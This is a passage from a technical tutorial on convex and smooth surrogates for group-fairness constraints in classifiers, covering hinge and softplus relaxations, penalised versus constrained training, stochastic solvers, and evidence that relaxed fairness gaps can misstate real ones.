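subject to that constraint, where ℓ is a convex loss such as the hinge and ρ > 0 controls how strongly the second term discourages complicated functions. By definition, a valid kernel never makes the double sum negative, and a quadratic function that is never negative is convex. The whole problem is therefore convex.

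At c = 0, a modified kernel can replace the constraint here too. Let g(x) be the average similarity of x to members of B minus its average similarity to members of A, and let D be the mean of g over B minus its mean over A. If D is positive, the kernel

k(x, x′) − g(x)g(x′)/D

removes the direction in which the two groups' mean features differ. Every model built on it has equal mean scores in the two groups. Unlike the substitution of one weight for another, this change leaves the penalty on complicated functions exactly as it was.

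With more than two groups, Oneto and Chiappa sum the absolute differences in mean score over all pairs of groups and limit the total. Each absolute difference is convex in the parameters, so the total is too.

### Hinge constraints

With a linear surrogate, one very low score can cancel several moderately high ones. In the example of eight applicants, the groups have equal means because the −3 in group B offsets three scores of 1. A hinge prevents this by counting every score below some point as zero.

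The hinge u(t) = max(0, 1 + t) lies above the step, so we can use it in the upper bound G from the first section:

G = (average of max(0, 1 + f) over B) + (average of max(0, 1 − f) over A) − 1.

The maximum of two linear functions is convex, so each hinge is convex in w and b, and so is their sum. For the eight applicants, both averages are 1.5 and G is 2, four times the real gap.

Limiting the gap by requiring G ≤ τ, with τ < 1, forces the classifier to score A higher than B on average. Since max(0, 1 + t) ≥ 1 + t, G is at least 1 + m_B − m_A. A's mean score must therefore exceed B's by at least 1 − τ, even if a classifier with equal means would have had no gap.

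Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, avoid the tilt by randomising decisions. Their classifier accepts a person with score t with probability 1/2 + t, cut off at 0 and 1. Anyone scoring above 1/2 is certain to be accepted, and anyone below −1/2 is certain to be rejected. The hinge

r(t) = max(0, 1/2 + t)

is never below this probability. If r takes the place of u in the formula for G, the result is a convex upper bound on the expected gap of the randomised classifier. It isn't a bound for a classifier that accepts everyone above zero, because r(0.1) is only 0.6 while such a classifier accepts a person with that score for certain. Goh and colleagues use this convex bound as a building block and then tighten it repeatedly, which leads to a non-convex problem overall.

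If all the parameters are zero, the randomised classifier accepts everyone with probability 1/2, and G is zero. We can therefore also impose the constraint with the groups swapped, H ≤ τ, and limit the expected gap from both sides. This was impossible for fixed decisions because u(0) had to be at least 1, whereas here r(0) is 1/2.

Imposing both limits keeps the scores small. The sum r(t) + r(−t) equals 1 when the score t is between −1/2 and 1/2, and outside that range it increases by the excess, |t| − 1/2. Adding G ≤ τ and H ≤ τ shows that the average excess in A plus the average excess in B is at most 2τ.

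Dividing the eight applicants' scores by six puts them in this range. The randomised classifier then accepts the members of A with probabilities 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the members of B with probabilities 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0. Both groups have an expected acceptance rate of 1/2, so the expected gap is zero. If the developer instead accepts everyone with a score above zero, the gap is 0.5 again. Goh and colleagues report that fixed decisions seemed to work better than randomised ones in practice, so a developer may well be tempted to switch to them.

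### A convex function for one side and a concave one for the other

Zhang, Wu and Wu criticise Goh and colleagues' constraint for working in one direction only, which leaves the classifier free to favour the other group. Their alternative, which Wu and colleagues also use, limits the gap from above with a convex function κ and from below with a concave function δ. Written with group averages, the two constraints are

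(average of κ(f) over B) + (average of κ(−f) over A) − 1 ≤ c₁,

(average of δ(f) over B) + (average of δ(−f) over A) − 1 ≥ −c₂.

The left side of the κ constraint is convex because it is a sum of convex functions. The left side of the δ constraint is concave, so multiplying it by −1 gives a convex function that must stay below c₂. The parameters that satisfy each constraint therefore form a convex set, as do the parameters that satisfy both.

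κ can be paired with δ(t) = 1 − κ(−t). For the hinge κ(t) = max(0, 1 + t), this gives δ(t) = min(1, t), which never lies above the step function. For the eight applicants, the relaxed gap is 2 under κ and −1 under δ, and the real gap of 0.5 lies between them.

Substituting 1 − κ(−t) for δ in the lower constraint turns it into the upper constraint with the groups swapped, so the pair is the same as G and H. When κ lies above the step, G + H ≥ 2, so c₁ and c₂ must add up to at least 2, and no classifier would satisfy both constraints if each were set to a tolerance of 0.05. Wu and colleagues instead calculate c₁ and c₂ separately, from bounds that connect the relaxed gap to the real one. Those bounds require both functions to have a positive slope at zero, as both halves of the hinge pair do.

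The difference in mean scores is a special case of this construction. If κ(t) = δ(t) = (1 + t)/2, the left sides of both constraints equal (m_B − m_A)/2.

### Why the order of substitution matters

These constructions all rewrite the gap in terms of B's acceptances and A's rejections, as in the first section, before inserting a surrogate. Without this step, one group's convex surrogate term would have a minus sign in front of it, which would make it concave.

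Zafar and colleagues' later method has this convex-concave form. According to *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, it is designed to give similar false negative and false positive rates across groups. A natural surrogate for a false negative is the shortfall max(0, −f), the amount by which a qualified person's score f falls below zero. The relaxed gap is the average shortfall among group A's qualified members minus the average among group B's. Correct decisions contribute nothing to this gap, but it is a difference between two convex functions.

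A case with one qualified person in each group shows that the constraint isn't convex:

| | Score in A | Score in B | Shortfall in A | Shortfall in B | Relaxed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first model rejects both people and the second accepts both, while their average accepts only the person in B. Wu and colleagues write that there are only heuristic methods for problems of this form, and that these methods find local optima.

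### Smoothing the hinge

The corner in the hinge is a problem for many fast algorithms, which need smooth functions. The usual smooth replacement for max(0, t) is the softplus function

s(t) = ln(1 + e^(βt))/β,

where the smoothing parameter β > 0 controls how sharply the curve bends. To smooth the hinge max(0, 1 + t), we use s(1 + t). The logistic loss is a softplus of the negative margin with β = 1.

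We can measure the error by rewriting the softplus as

s(t) = max(0, t) + ln(1 + e^(−β|t|))/β.

The last term is the approximation error. It is always positive, reaches its maximum of ln 2/β at the corner, and shrinks quickly on either side. This form is also better for computation, since e^(βt) overflows when βt is large, while e^(−β|t|) never exceeds 1.

The second derivative of the softplus is βp(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−βt)). It is never negative, so the softplus is convex, and it is at most β/4, so the gradient changes at a rate of at most L = β/4. A larger β makes the approximation more accurate but increases L, which forces a gradient algorithm to take shorter steps:

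| β | Largest error per person | Largest error in G | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.139 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 25 |

The error in G can be twice the error for one person because G adds an average over B to an average over A. Since the softplus lies above the hinge, the smoothed constraint is slightly stricter, and any guarantee from the hinge constraint still holds. To avoid excluding classifiers that satisfied the hinge constraint, we can raise the limit by 2 ln 2/β, but this loosens the guarantee by the same amount.

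Smoothing can also apply to the loss alone. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) replaces the hinge loss of a support vector machine with a twice-differentiable approximation and puts the fairness penalty directly on the score. Its theory uses the first and second derivatives of the loss. The decision rule can remain a step function, and the paper computes the actual demographic parity gap from the decisions.

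Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II*, test their optimisation algorithm on fairness constraints with two surrogates for Goh and colleagues' acceptance probability. One is the hinge max(0, 1/2 + t), and the other is the smooth function

log₄(1 + e^t).

This is a softplus with β = 1, divided by ln 4 (about 1.39). The division makes the function equal 1/2 at a score of zero, like the acceptance probability it replaces. As with the hinge r, a model with all parameters at zero therefore has no relaxed gap, and we can limit both sides. The function is very smooth, with L of about 0.18.

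However, the base-4 logarithm isn't an upper bound on the acceptance probability. The probability reaches 1 at t = 0.5, where the logarithm is only 0.70, and the logarithm doesn't reach 1 until t = ln 3, or about 1.10. The surrogate is below the probability for all scores between 0 and ln 3, so the constraint doesn't guarantee a bound on the expected gap of the randomised classifier. A softplus of 1/2 + t is above the probability and gives a smooth constraint with that guarantee. For fixed decisions, log₂(1 + e^t) is above the step because it equals 1 at zero and keeps rising, but like every such function, it can limit only one side at a useful tolerance.

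### Converting equal opportunity and ratio constraints

For equal opportunity, we take each average only over people whose true label is positive. Because the labels are fixed data, this changes only which people enter the sums, and the proofs of convexity still hold. In the linear constraint, d becomes the difference between the mean features of people with positive labels in B and in A. The kernel constraint that Oneto and Chiappa derive for two groups has this form, with each sᵢ based only on similarity to people with positive labels.

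Equalized odds needs a second set of constraints for people with negative labels. The problem is still convex with both sets. In the linear version with c = 0, each of the two equations normally reduces the number of free weights by one.

A ratio constraint needs a rearrangement first. One half of the four-fifths rule is 0.8 × (rate in B) ≤ (rate in A). Replacing A's acceptance rate with 1 minus its rejection rate gives

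0.8 × (acceptance rate in B) + (rejection rate in A) ≤ 1.

For the eight applicants, the left side is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.35, which violates the rule. Both terms are now counts with positive weights, so we can replace them with convex surrogates:

0.8 × (average of u(f) over B) + (average of u(−f) over A) ≤ 1.

The other half of the rule swaps the groups. With the hinge max(0, 1 + t), no classifier can satisfy both halves. With max(0, 1/2 + t) or the base-4 logarithm, a model with all parameters at zero satisfies both, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9. Lin and Zhang impose both halves in this way on the COMPAS data, with a stricter minimum ratio of 0.9.

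The linear surrogate needs an offset to express a ratio, because mean scores can be negative. If we replace each acceptance rate with 1/2 plus the mean score, the first half of the rule becomes 0.8m_B − m_A ≤ 0.1. The constant b no longer cancels, so raising everyone's score by 1 lowers the left side by 0.2. A developer could therefore satisfy the constraint by accepting more people from both groups, which the original rule also allows.

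The same rearrangement works for some ratios whose denominator depends on the decisions. Goh and colleagues use the example of precision, the share of accepted people who are truly qualified. A minimum precision of 90% is equivalent to

0.9 × (false positives) + 0.1 × (false negatives) ≤ 0.1 × (number of qualified people).

Again, every count on the left has a positive weight. A developer could impose this minimum on each group separately. Requiring the two groups to have equal precision is harder, because clearing both denominators multiplies one group's counts by the other's, so the constraint is no longer a weighted sum of rates.

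The table below gives the properties of each constraint for a linear score. The last column refers to the relaxed gap.

| Surrogate | Function of the score t | Convex | Smooth | Sides limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean scores | t | yes | yes | both |
| Hinge above the step | max(0, 1 + t) | yes | no | one, for τ below 1 |
| Hinge for randomised decisions | max(0, 1/2 + t) | yes | no | one, or both if imposed twice |
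| Softplus | hinge with its corner rounded | yes | yes, L = β/4 | same as the hinge it replaces |
| Base-4 logarithm | log₄(1 + e^t) | yes | yes, L ≈ 0.18 | one, or both if imposed twice |
| Convex and concave pair | κ(t) above, δ(t) below | yes | if κ and δ are | both, with separate limits |
| Difference in shortfalls | max(0, −t) in both groups | no | no | both |

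## Solving the relaxed problem

A developer can limit the relaxed gap during training in two ways. One is to minimise the training loss subject to a hard limit on the relaxed gap. The other is to add the relaxed gap to the loss with a penalty weight λ and minimise the sum. If J(w) is the training loss and R(w) the relaxed gap, where w stands for all the model's parameters, the two problems are

minimise J(w) subject to R(w) ≤ c, and

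minimise J(w) + λR(w), with λ ≥ 0.

The constrained form lets the developer set the limit directly, while the penalised form works with ordinary training software. If J and R are both convex, the two forms have the same solutions for matching values of λ and c.

### Why the two forms agree

Suppose ŵ minimises the penalised objective, and take any other model w whose relaxed gap is no larger. Then

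J(ŵ) + λR(ŵ) ≤ J(w) + λR(w) ≤ J(w) + λR(ŵ),

so J(ŵ) ≤ J(w). The penalised solution therefore has the lowest loss of any model that is at least as fair by the relaxed measure, so it solves the constrained problem with c = R(ŵ). This half of the argument doesn't need convexity.

Let v(c) be the lowest loss J(w) attainable when the relaxed fairness measure R(w) is at most c. Raising c loosens the limit, so v never increases with c. It is also convex. If w₁ and w₂ are the solutions for two limits, their average satisfies the average limit because R is convex, and its loss is at most the average of their losses because J is convex.

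If some model satisfies the constraint with room to spare, there is a straight line that touches the curve at c and never rises above it. Call its slope −λ. For any model w, we can compare the curve with this line at the limit R(w), which gives

J(w) ≥ v(R(w)) ≥ v(c) − λ(R(w) − c).

Rearranging gives J(w) + λR(w) ≥ v(c) + λc. The constrained solution has loss v(c) and a relaxed gap of at most c, so no model has a lower penalised objective than the constrained solution.

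This λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the training loss rises as the fairness limit in the relaxed problem is tightened. If λ = 0.1, tightening the limit by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.001. If the limit doesn't bind, λ is zero. Because λ is measured in surrogate loss per unit of relaxed gap, it is not comparable with the rate t on the exact trade-off curve.

Despite the equivalence, the developer doesn't know in advance which λ matches a given limit c. Raising λ never increases the relaxed gap of the solution, so the developer can find the right value by bisection, but each trial requires another training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, also object that a penalty makes a requirement easy to weaken unnoticed, because lowering λ can look like routine tuning, whereas raising c openly changes the requirement. They accept penalties for soft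 preferences but recommend constraints when a requirement is non-negotiable.

### Where the equivalence fails

Without convexity, minimising the penalised objective may not produce the constrained solution for any λ. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, x lies between 0 and π/2, the loss is cos x and the constrained quantity is sin x. If sin x may be at most 0.6, the lowest attainable loss is 0.8, and the multiplier at that point is 0.75. But the penalised objective cos x + 0.75 sin x reaches its maximum there, at 1.25, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2.

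Any λ below 1 gives sin x = 1, and any λ above 1 gives sin x = 0. The penalty can only reach points on the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, and here the curve lies above that envelope everywhere between its two ends. A developer who sees the gap jump from too large to zero as λ rises slightly may have this problem, and a finer search for λ won't solve it.

### One step of penalised logistic regression

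Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, applied their fairness constraint to logistic regression and support vector machines. For logistic regression, if the unconstrained model favours B, the penalised objective is

F(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ w·d + (ρ/2)‖w‖².

Here w again holds only the feature weights, and d is B's mean feature vector minus A's. The last term, known as a ridge penalty, keeps the weights finite. Let pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−f(xᵢ))) be the predicted probability of a positive label, and let ỹᵢ be 1 for positive labels and 0 for negative ones. The gradient is

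- for the weights: (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − ỹᵢ)xᵢ + λd + ρw;
- for the constant b: (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − ỹᵢ).

The fairness term adds the same vector λd at every step, whatever the current weights. Consider four people whose group means match the earlier two-feature example, so that d = (1, −2):

| Group | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| B | (3, 1) | +1 |
| B | (1, 1) | −1 |
| A | (2, 2) | +1 |
| A | (0, 4) | −1 |

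If all parameters start at zero, every pᵢ is 1/2. The loss gradient is (−0.5, 0.25) for the weights and 0 for b. With λ = 0.1, the fairness term adds (0.1, −0.2), for a total of (−0.4, 0.05). The ridge term contributes nothing yet because the weights are zero. Moving against the gradient with a step size of 0.5 gives w = (0.2, −0.025).

| | Weights after one step | Logistic loss | Relaxed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
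| λ = 0 | (0.25, −0.125) | 0.559 | 0.5 |
| λ = 0.1 | (0.2, −0.025) | 0.602 | 0.25 |

Both models ended with a loss below the initial 0.693, and the penalty halved the relaxed gap. However, both models accept everyone in B and one of the two people in A, so the actual fairness gap is 0.5 for both.

The signed penalty λ w·d keeps raising A's scores relative to the other group's even after the mean scores are equal. Squaring w·d avoids this. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* uses a penalty that, for two groups, is proportional to (w·d)². This penalty is convex, and its gradient is proportional to (w·d)d, so a step against the gradient moves the mean scores towards each other, and the gradient is zero once they are equal.

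### Imposing the limit directly

With the linear surrogate, we can enforce a hard limit by projection. After each ordinary gradient step, if w·d exceeds c, we move w to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint:

w ← w − ((w·d − c)/‖d‖²)d.

In the example, the step without a penalty gives a relaxed gap of 0.5. With c = 0.25, projection subtracts 0.05 × (1, −2) and gives (0.2, −0.025), the same weights as the penalised step. For this step, projection is therefore equivalent to using a penalty with the required λ.

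Hinge and softplus constraints have no such simple formula. For these, a primal-dual method adjusts λ during training, alternating a gradient step on the parameters with the update

λ ← max(0, λ + a(R(w) − c)),

where a is a step size. The penalty weight rises while the model violates the limit and falls when there is room to spare. A two-sided limit needs one multiplier for each side. Ramirez and colleagues found that the updates added about 5% to the running time in one test and less than 2% in another.

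Another approach penalises the squared violation, (γ/2)(R(w) − c)², whenever R(w) exceeds c. Huang, Zhang and Alacaoglu (2025), in *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints*, explain why methods that rely on this penalty alone become unstable. At the solution, γ times the violation equals the multiplier, so if the multiplier is 0.1, reducing the violation to 0.001 requires γ = 100. In the example with four people, this value of γ adds a curvature of γ‖d‖² = 500 along d, compared with about 2 for the rest of the objective, so the safe step size shrinks accordingly.

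An augmented Lagrangian method uses both λ and the squared term. Because λ enforces the limit, γ can stay moderate. The squared term also damps oscillation. In the cosine example, plain updates of λ don't converge, but Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent form of damping and reached the constrained solution at all eight limits they tried.

### What smoothness buys

If the gradient of F changes at a rate of at most L, a gradient step of size s lowers the objective by at least

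s(1 − Ls/2)‖∇F‖².

Any step size s below 2/L therefore lowers the objective, and s = 1/L gives the largest guaranteed decrease. For logistic regression, L is at most ρ plus a quarter of the largest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ, where each x has a 1 appended for the constant. For the four people and ρ = 0.1, this bound is about 2, which is why the step size is 0.5.

A hinge has no such L. Its slope jumps at the corner, so a fixed step can overshoot back and forth across it indefinitely. Subgradient methods, which use any valid slope at a corner, avoid this by shrinking their steps, but then progress is slow. The standard worst-case results for convex problems are:

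| Objective | Method | Steps for an error of ε, up to a constant | Effect of asking for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not smooth | Subgradient | 1/ε² | 100 times as many steps |
| Smooth | Gradient descent | 1/ε | 10 times as many |
| Smooth | Accelerated gradient | 1/√ε | about 3 times as many |
| Smooth, with curvature of at least μ > 0 | Gradient descent | (L/μ) log(1/ε) | a fixed number of extra steps |

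The rate in the last row is called linear convergence, because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. The fairness constraint also affects how much computation is needed. The bound that Lin and Zhang prove for smooth constrained problems grows with √(λL/μ), where λ is the sum of the multipliers at the solution and at least 1, so quadrupling λ doubles the bound.

We can solve non-smooth problems of moderate size without subgradients by replacing each hinge max(0, 1 + f(xᵢ)) with an extra variable that must be at least 0 and at least 1 + f(xᵢ). A support vector machine with hinge fairness constraints then becomes a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle to high accuracy. This adds variables for every person, so it works better for datasets of thousands of people than for datasets of millions.

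### Evidence on smooth and non-smooth surrogates

In their COMPAS test, published in September 2026, Lin and Zhang used 4,115 examples in the objective and 3,099 in the constraints, with the latter split into groups of 2,462 and 637. The smooth version combined the logistic loss with the base-4 logarithm in the constraints, and the non-smooth version used the hinge loss in both the objective and the constraints.

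The algorithm models the problem with tangent planes at the points it has tried and penalises constraint violations in proportion to their size. Unlike a squared penalty, this linear penalty gives the exact constrained solution once its coefficient exceeds the sum of the Lagrange multipliers. The algorithm searches for a suitable coefficient, which in both versions ended at its starting value of 2.

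Both versions came within 10⁻⁶ of the optimal loss and of satisfying the constraints, but only the smooth one converged linearly. In both cases, the algorithm needed fewer gradient evaluations than the level-set method it was compared with. Because the two versions differ in the loss as well as the constraints, the experiment can't show how much of the difference in convergence comes from the fairness surrogate.

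An earlier comparison isolates the surrogate better. In the supplement to *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) kept logistic regression as the model and changed only the function in the fairness penalty. They used L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, and counted iterations over five random splits of the data. On the Adult census data, they compared logistic and hinge upper bounds for demographic parity. On COMPAS, they compared the softplus log(1 + e^t) with max(0, t) for equal opportunity, using a nonconvex difference between groups.

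The logistic versions converged faster and more consistently in both tests. Plain gradient descent was orders of magnitude slower with either surrogate, so for data of this size the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the hinge's lack of smoothness. Every run took less than a minute and started from the solution for the previous λ, which reduced the computation needed to solve the problem for a whole range of penalty weights.

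### Large datasets and mini-batches

Computing the full gradient at every step takes a lot of computation when the data cover millions of people. Stochastic methods instead estimate it from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. Their convergence guarantees generally require the estimate to be unbiased, meaning correct on average. An unbiased estimate is easy to get for the loss, which is an average over people, but harder for the relaxed gap, which compares averages over two groups.

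A linear score with the linear surrogate avoids the difficulty because we can compute d in one pass over the data. After that, λd is exact at every step and only the loss needs a mini-batch. If the data arrive as a stream, *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* updates running averages of the features and group memberships with each new person, then takes a gradient step without revisiting earlier data.

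Hinge constraints and neural networks need estimates of group averages from each batch. Suppose group A makes up 1% of the population and each batch contains 32 people. Then 72% of batches contain nobody from A, so their average over A is undefined. Code that substitutes zero captures only 28% of A's contribution on average. Dividing the sum over A by the expected number of members instead of the actual number removes this bias but makes the estimates very noisy.

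The better solution is to draw a fixed number of examples from each group, say 16 and 16. Each group average is then unbiased, and so is the gradient of a relaxed gap that adds or subtracts these averages. However, A now supplies half the batch but only 1% of the population, and *FairBatch* (2020) notes that changing the sampling shares biases the gradient of the overall loss. To correct this, we average the loss gradient within each group and weight the two averages by p_A and p_B.

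A stochastic primal-dual method for the constraint G ≤ τ then repeats four steps:

1. Draw fixed numbers of people from A and B.
2. Estimate G, its gradient and the reweighted gradient of the loss.
3. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss plus λ times G.
4. Add a small multiple of G − τ to λ, and set λ to zero if it turns negative.

For convex problems, the usual guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, since the latest values keep fluctuating. Some variants are designed for stricter compliance, such as the algorithm in *Conservative Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (2020). In a fair-classification test, it satisfied the constraint more strictly than a competing method, with almost the same accuracy. Huang and colleagues' method handles nonconvex losses if the constraints are linear. It needs one sample per step, but the total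 number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error, so halving the error can take 16 times as many samples.

Squared penalties have a second source of bias, which fixed group counts don't remove. The average of a squared estimate is the square of the true value plus the variance of the estimate. If scores have variance 1 in both groups and the true means are equal, batches with 16 examples from each group give an average squared gap of 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.125 instead of 0. Since this excess is proportional to the variance of the scores, minimising it pulls all the scores together even when the group means are already equal.

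One way to avoid a biased gradient is to split each batch in two and multiply the gap from one half by the gradient from the other. The halves are independent, so the product is correct on average. This requires at least two people from each group. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) applies the same idea to all pairs of different people in the batch, with a penalty on the distance between the groups' score distributions. In its experiments with small neural networks on a drug-use dataset, the results depended heavily on batch size when the gradient was biased and hardly at all when it was unbiased.

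Another remedy uses the identity

g²/2 = the maximum over q of (qg − q²/2).

For a fixed q, the right side is linear in the gap g, so a batch with fixed group counts gives an unbiased estimate of it. Training then alternates between lowering the objective over the model's parameters and raising it over q. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) uses such a min-max form to penalize dependence between predictions and group membership. Its successor, *Dr. FERMI* (2023), warns that the naive mini-batch version of its objective doesn't converge and may produce unfair models.

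### Signs of numerical trouble

A training log should record the loss, the relaxed gap, λ and each group's acceptance rate. These are usually enough to identify the common failures.

If the loss drops quickly and then barely moves, the features may be badly scaled. Suppose one feature is income in dollars, with a mean of 50,000, and another is a yes/no answer coded as 0 or 1. The bound on L is then at least 50,000²/4, or about 600 million, which limits the safe step to a few billionths. At that step size the weight on the yes/no answer hardly changes, but a larger step makes the loss diverge. Bendekgey and Sudderth rescale each feature by its minimum and maximum before training. Rescaling changes the effect of the ridge penalty, so ρ should be tuned afterwards.

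When a group is very small, λ keeps jumping instead of settling, and different random seeds produce noticeably different models. If scores have variance 1, the mean score of 20 people has a standard error of 0.22, which can easily exceed the limit on the relaxed gap. Drawing more people from the small group in each batch and updating λ in smaller steps reduce the noise from sampling batches, but they can't make up for having only 20 people in the training data.

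If the tolerance is infeasible, λ grows without limit. Each update adds a multiple of the violation to λ, so λ keeps rising if no model can bring the violation below some positive amount. This happens if a developer imposes both G ≤ 0.05 and H ≤ 0.05 with the hinge max(0, 1 + t), because the two violations then always add up to at least 1.9. We can check feasibility by ignoring the loss and minimising the largest violation. If the problem is convex, a minimum above zero proves that no model satisfies the constraints. If the minimum is zero or below, the updates may need more time or a larger step size.

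A constant classifier can appear both fair and accurate, because its relaxed gap is zero under the linear surrogate and, if 75% of labels are negative, rejecting everyone is 75% accurate. The signs of a constant classifier are feature weights close to zero, nearly identical scores, and acceptance rates of 0% or 100% in both groups. Possible causes include an excessive weight on a squared penalty, a limit c very small relative to the scores, and the mini-batch bias that shrinks the variance of the scores. A constant classifier can also be the true solution if the features predict the label only through group membership. Solving the problem again on the full data with a slightly looser limit helps distinguish these cases.

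The weights may instead grow at every step while the objective keeps falling. With a signed penalty and no ridge term, this can mean λ is too large for the objective to have a minimum.

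## Checking whether the decisions themselves are fair

A solver can satisfy a relaxed constraint to six decimal places and still return an unfair classifier, because the constraint limits a function of the scores, while the decisions depend only on their signs. The eight applicants from the first section show how much a relaxed gap can differ from the real one. Group A has scores 3, −1, −1, −1 and group B has scores 1, 1, 1, −3. The table compares the real fairness gap with two relaxed gaps: the difference in mean scores, and the hinge version G, which uses max(0, 1 + t).

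| Scores | Real gap | Difference in means | Hinge version G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| All divided by ten | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| All raised by 2 | −0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| All lowered by 2 | −0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| B's lowest score cut from −3 to −7 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| One of B's scores raised from 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The original scores satisfy the linear constraint at any limit, even though B's acceptance rate is three times A's. The hinge version is never below the real gap, but here it overstates it, with a value of 2 when no real gap can exceed 1.

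### Intercept, scale and extreme scores

The constant b cancels in the difference in means, so under the linear constraint the training loss alone determines b, even though the real gap depends on b. The hinge version generally depends on b, but for the eight applicants it equals 2 at every shift between −2 and 2, while the real gap changes sign over that range.

The scale of the scores matters too. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the hinge is a straight line over the whole range, and

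G = 1 + (m_B − m_A).

Shrinking the scores thus turns the hinge version into the difference in means plus 1, so the second row is exactly 1. Multiplying the original scores by ten gives 15.5. The scale of the scores depends on the ridge penalty and on how well the features separate the labels, so the same limit can be strict for one model and loose for another.

The last two rows of the table concern single extreme scores. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, write the error of a surrogate φ as a sum over people:

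real gap − relaxed gap = (average of 1(f > 0) − φ(f) over B) − (average of 1(f > 0) − φ(f) over A).

With φ(t) = t, the three accepted members of B have no error because their scores are exactly 1. The fourth has an error of 0 − (−3) = 3, so B's average error is 0.75. In A, the errors are −2, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.25. The difference between the two averages is 0.5, which accounts for the entire real gap.

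Under the linear surrogate, a person's error grows with their distance from the threshold. Training can therefore lower B's mean by 1 without changing a decision, by moving one rejected member's score from −3 to −7. Yao and colleagues call this the problem of large margin points and argue that it also makes the relaxed gap unstable. A surrogate that stays between 0 and 1, such as the sigmoid, keeps the relaxed gap between −1 and 1. Separate bounds can be proved for such a surrogate, but it isn't convex.

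The linear constraint can also exclude fair classifiers. Wu and colleagues give one small dataset on which the relaxed gap is 0 but the real gap is 0.25, and another on which the real gap is 0 but the relaxed gap is 0.5.

Donini and colleagues' guarantee for the linear surrogate bounds the real gap by the relaxed gap plus a term that measures how far the scores are, on average, from +1 and −1. But this term is non-convex, so a developer can't easily limit it during training. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that checking the term after training is unnecessary, because the developer can then compute the real gap directly.

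### A counterexample with two features

Eight people could be a freak case, so Lohaus and colleagues built a larger example. It has 600 people, two features and two equally large groups:

- In B, the positive labels lie around (2.5, 2.5) and the negative labels around (4.5, −1.5).
- In A, the negative labels lie around (2, −2), while the positive labels form one cluster around (3, −1) and a tighter one around (1, 4).

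If A's two positive clusters are equally large, the mean features are (3.5, 0.5) in B and (2, −0.25) in A. The score x₂ − x₁/2 then has a mean of −1.25 in both groups. It satisfies the linear constraint exactly, whatever the threshold. The Gaussian distributions that generated the data give the following rates:

| Threshold on x₂ − x₁/2 | Accepted in B | Accepted in A | Real gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
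| −1 | 49% | 29% | 0.20 | 13% |
| 1.25 | 25% | 25% | 0.00 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 22% | −0.16 | 35% |

The relaxed gap is zero in every row. A threshold near −1 gives the fewest errors for this score, so minimising the loss will tend to favour the row with a gap of 20 percentage points.

Lohaus and colleagues plotted the real gap over a range of slopes and intercepts, alongside the linear surrogate, the convex-concave surrogate and both halves of Wu and colleagues' hinge pair. None of the four reproduced the regions where the real gap is close to zero. The convex-concave surrogate was closer than the linear one, but it is not convex.

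### What happened on real data

The same authors then tested the linear constraint on six datasets, with group membership removed from the features and the limit set to zero. They used two kinds of kernel model, one with a linear boundary and one with a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries. The results below are for Zafar and colleagues' version of the constraint, averaged over ten runs on held-out data. Each cell gives the value without the constraint, then with it.

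| Dataset and kernel | Relaxed gap | Real gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 0.25 → 0.21 | 16% → 16% |
| Adult, linear | 0.86 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.00 | 19% → 24% |
| Adult, Gaussian | 0.52 → 0.02 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 18% → 18% |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.03 | 19% → 23% |
| Dutch census, Gaussian | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 19% → 20% |
| Communities and Crime, Gaussian | 2.64 → 0.22 | 0.67 → 0.45 | 14% → 20% |

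On CelebA, where the task is to predict from descriptions of a face whether the person is smiling, the constraint reduced the relaxed gap by 96% but the real gap by only 16%. On Adult with the Gaussian kernel, the real gap hardly changed. The constraint worked well on the Dutch data with a linear kernel. It also reached a gap of zero on Adult with a linear kernel, but only because the model gave nearly everyone the same decision. The model's error was 24%, which is the error of a constant classifier on those data.

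Lohaus and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of the Gaussian models. A flexible model can shift the scores of a few selected people far enough to equalise the means, with little effect on anyone else. In a separate test on 1,000 people from Adult, changing the fairness limit did not change the real gap when the penalty on complicated functions was weak. A tighter limit made the decisions fairer only when the penalty was stronger.

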